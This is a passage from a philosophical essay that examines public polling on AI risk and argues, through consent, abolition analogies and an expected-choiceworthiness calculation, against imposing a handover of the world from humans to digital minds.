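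Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the method of a more recent survey. The firm questioned 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, two-thirds of respondents thought AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

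These answers suggest that many people would refuse the handover, but neither survey included a question about it. Someone who supports a ban because she fears an accident might still be willing to make way for happier minds if it could be done safely. Others might want AI as a tool but never as a successor.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Ranking other issues higher isn't evidence that voters accept extinction, just as a smoker who expects to die of lung cancer but worries more about the rent hasn't agreed to die.

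Some people want AI to take over, but they can speak only for themselves. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool for human flourishing.

### Acting without consent

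A defender of replacement might say that nobody's agreement is needed. Governments abolished slavery over slaveholders' objections, without having to ask what the slaveholders' idealized selves would want, because enslaved people had a right to be free. If digital minds have a strong enough claim to the world, humans could be justified in acting together to cede it, even though Mara and Ines object. Shiller's argument for replacement is of this general kind, and appeals to consent don't refute it.

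But then the digital minds' claim justifies the handover, and the 95 endorsements are at most evidence that the claim is good. The claim also has to be large enough to justify what humans would lose. Abolition required slaveholders to free people, but it didn't require them to die out. A digital mind could have a right to a decent life and a fair share of the world without having a right to all of it. A total utilitarian would reply that any resources humans kept would do more good elsewhere, but Mara can reject total utilitarianism without getting any facts wrong.

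Steingrüber and Baum point out that certainty about what we had most reason to do could by itself justify coercing people who disagreed. Nobody has that certainty about replacement. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend one rule for acting without it, which is to "maximise expected choiceworthiness". This means multiplying how much better or worse an action is according to each moral theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adding up the results.

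Suppose we give a probability of *p* to a theory that counts the digital being's gain of 1,000 in full, so that ceding the world is better by 950. A rival theory counts only Mara's loss, so that ceding is worse by 50. The rule recommends ceding whenever

950*p* > 50(1 − *p*), that is, whenever *p* > 0.05.

If the digital being stood to gain a million, a probability of just over 0.00005 would be enough. Someone who was 99.99 percent sure that Mara's loss was all that mattered would then still have to cede the world. This assumes that we can measure both theories' verdicts on a single scale, which is controversial. Even if we can, anyone who imposed the handover for this reason would be overruling Ines because of a theory they thought was almost certainly false.
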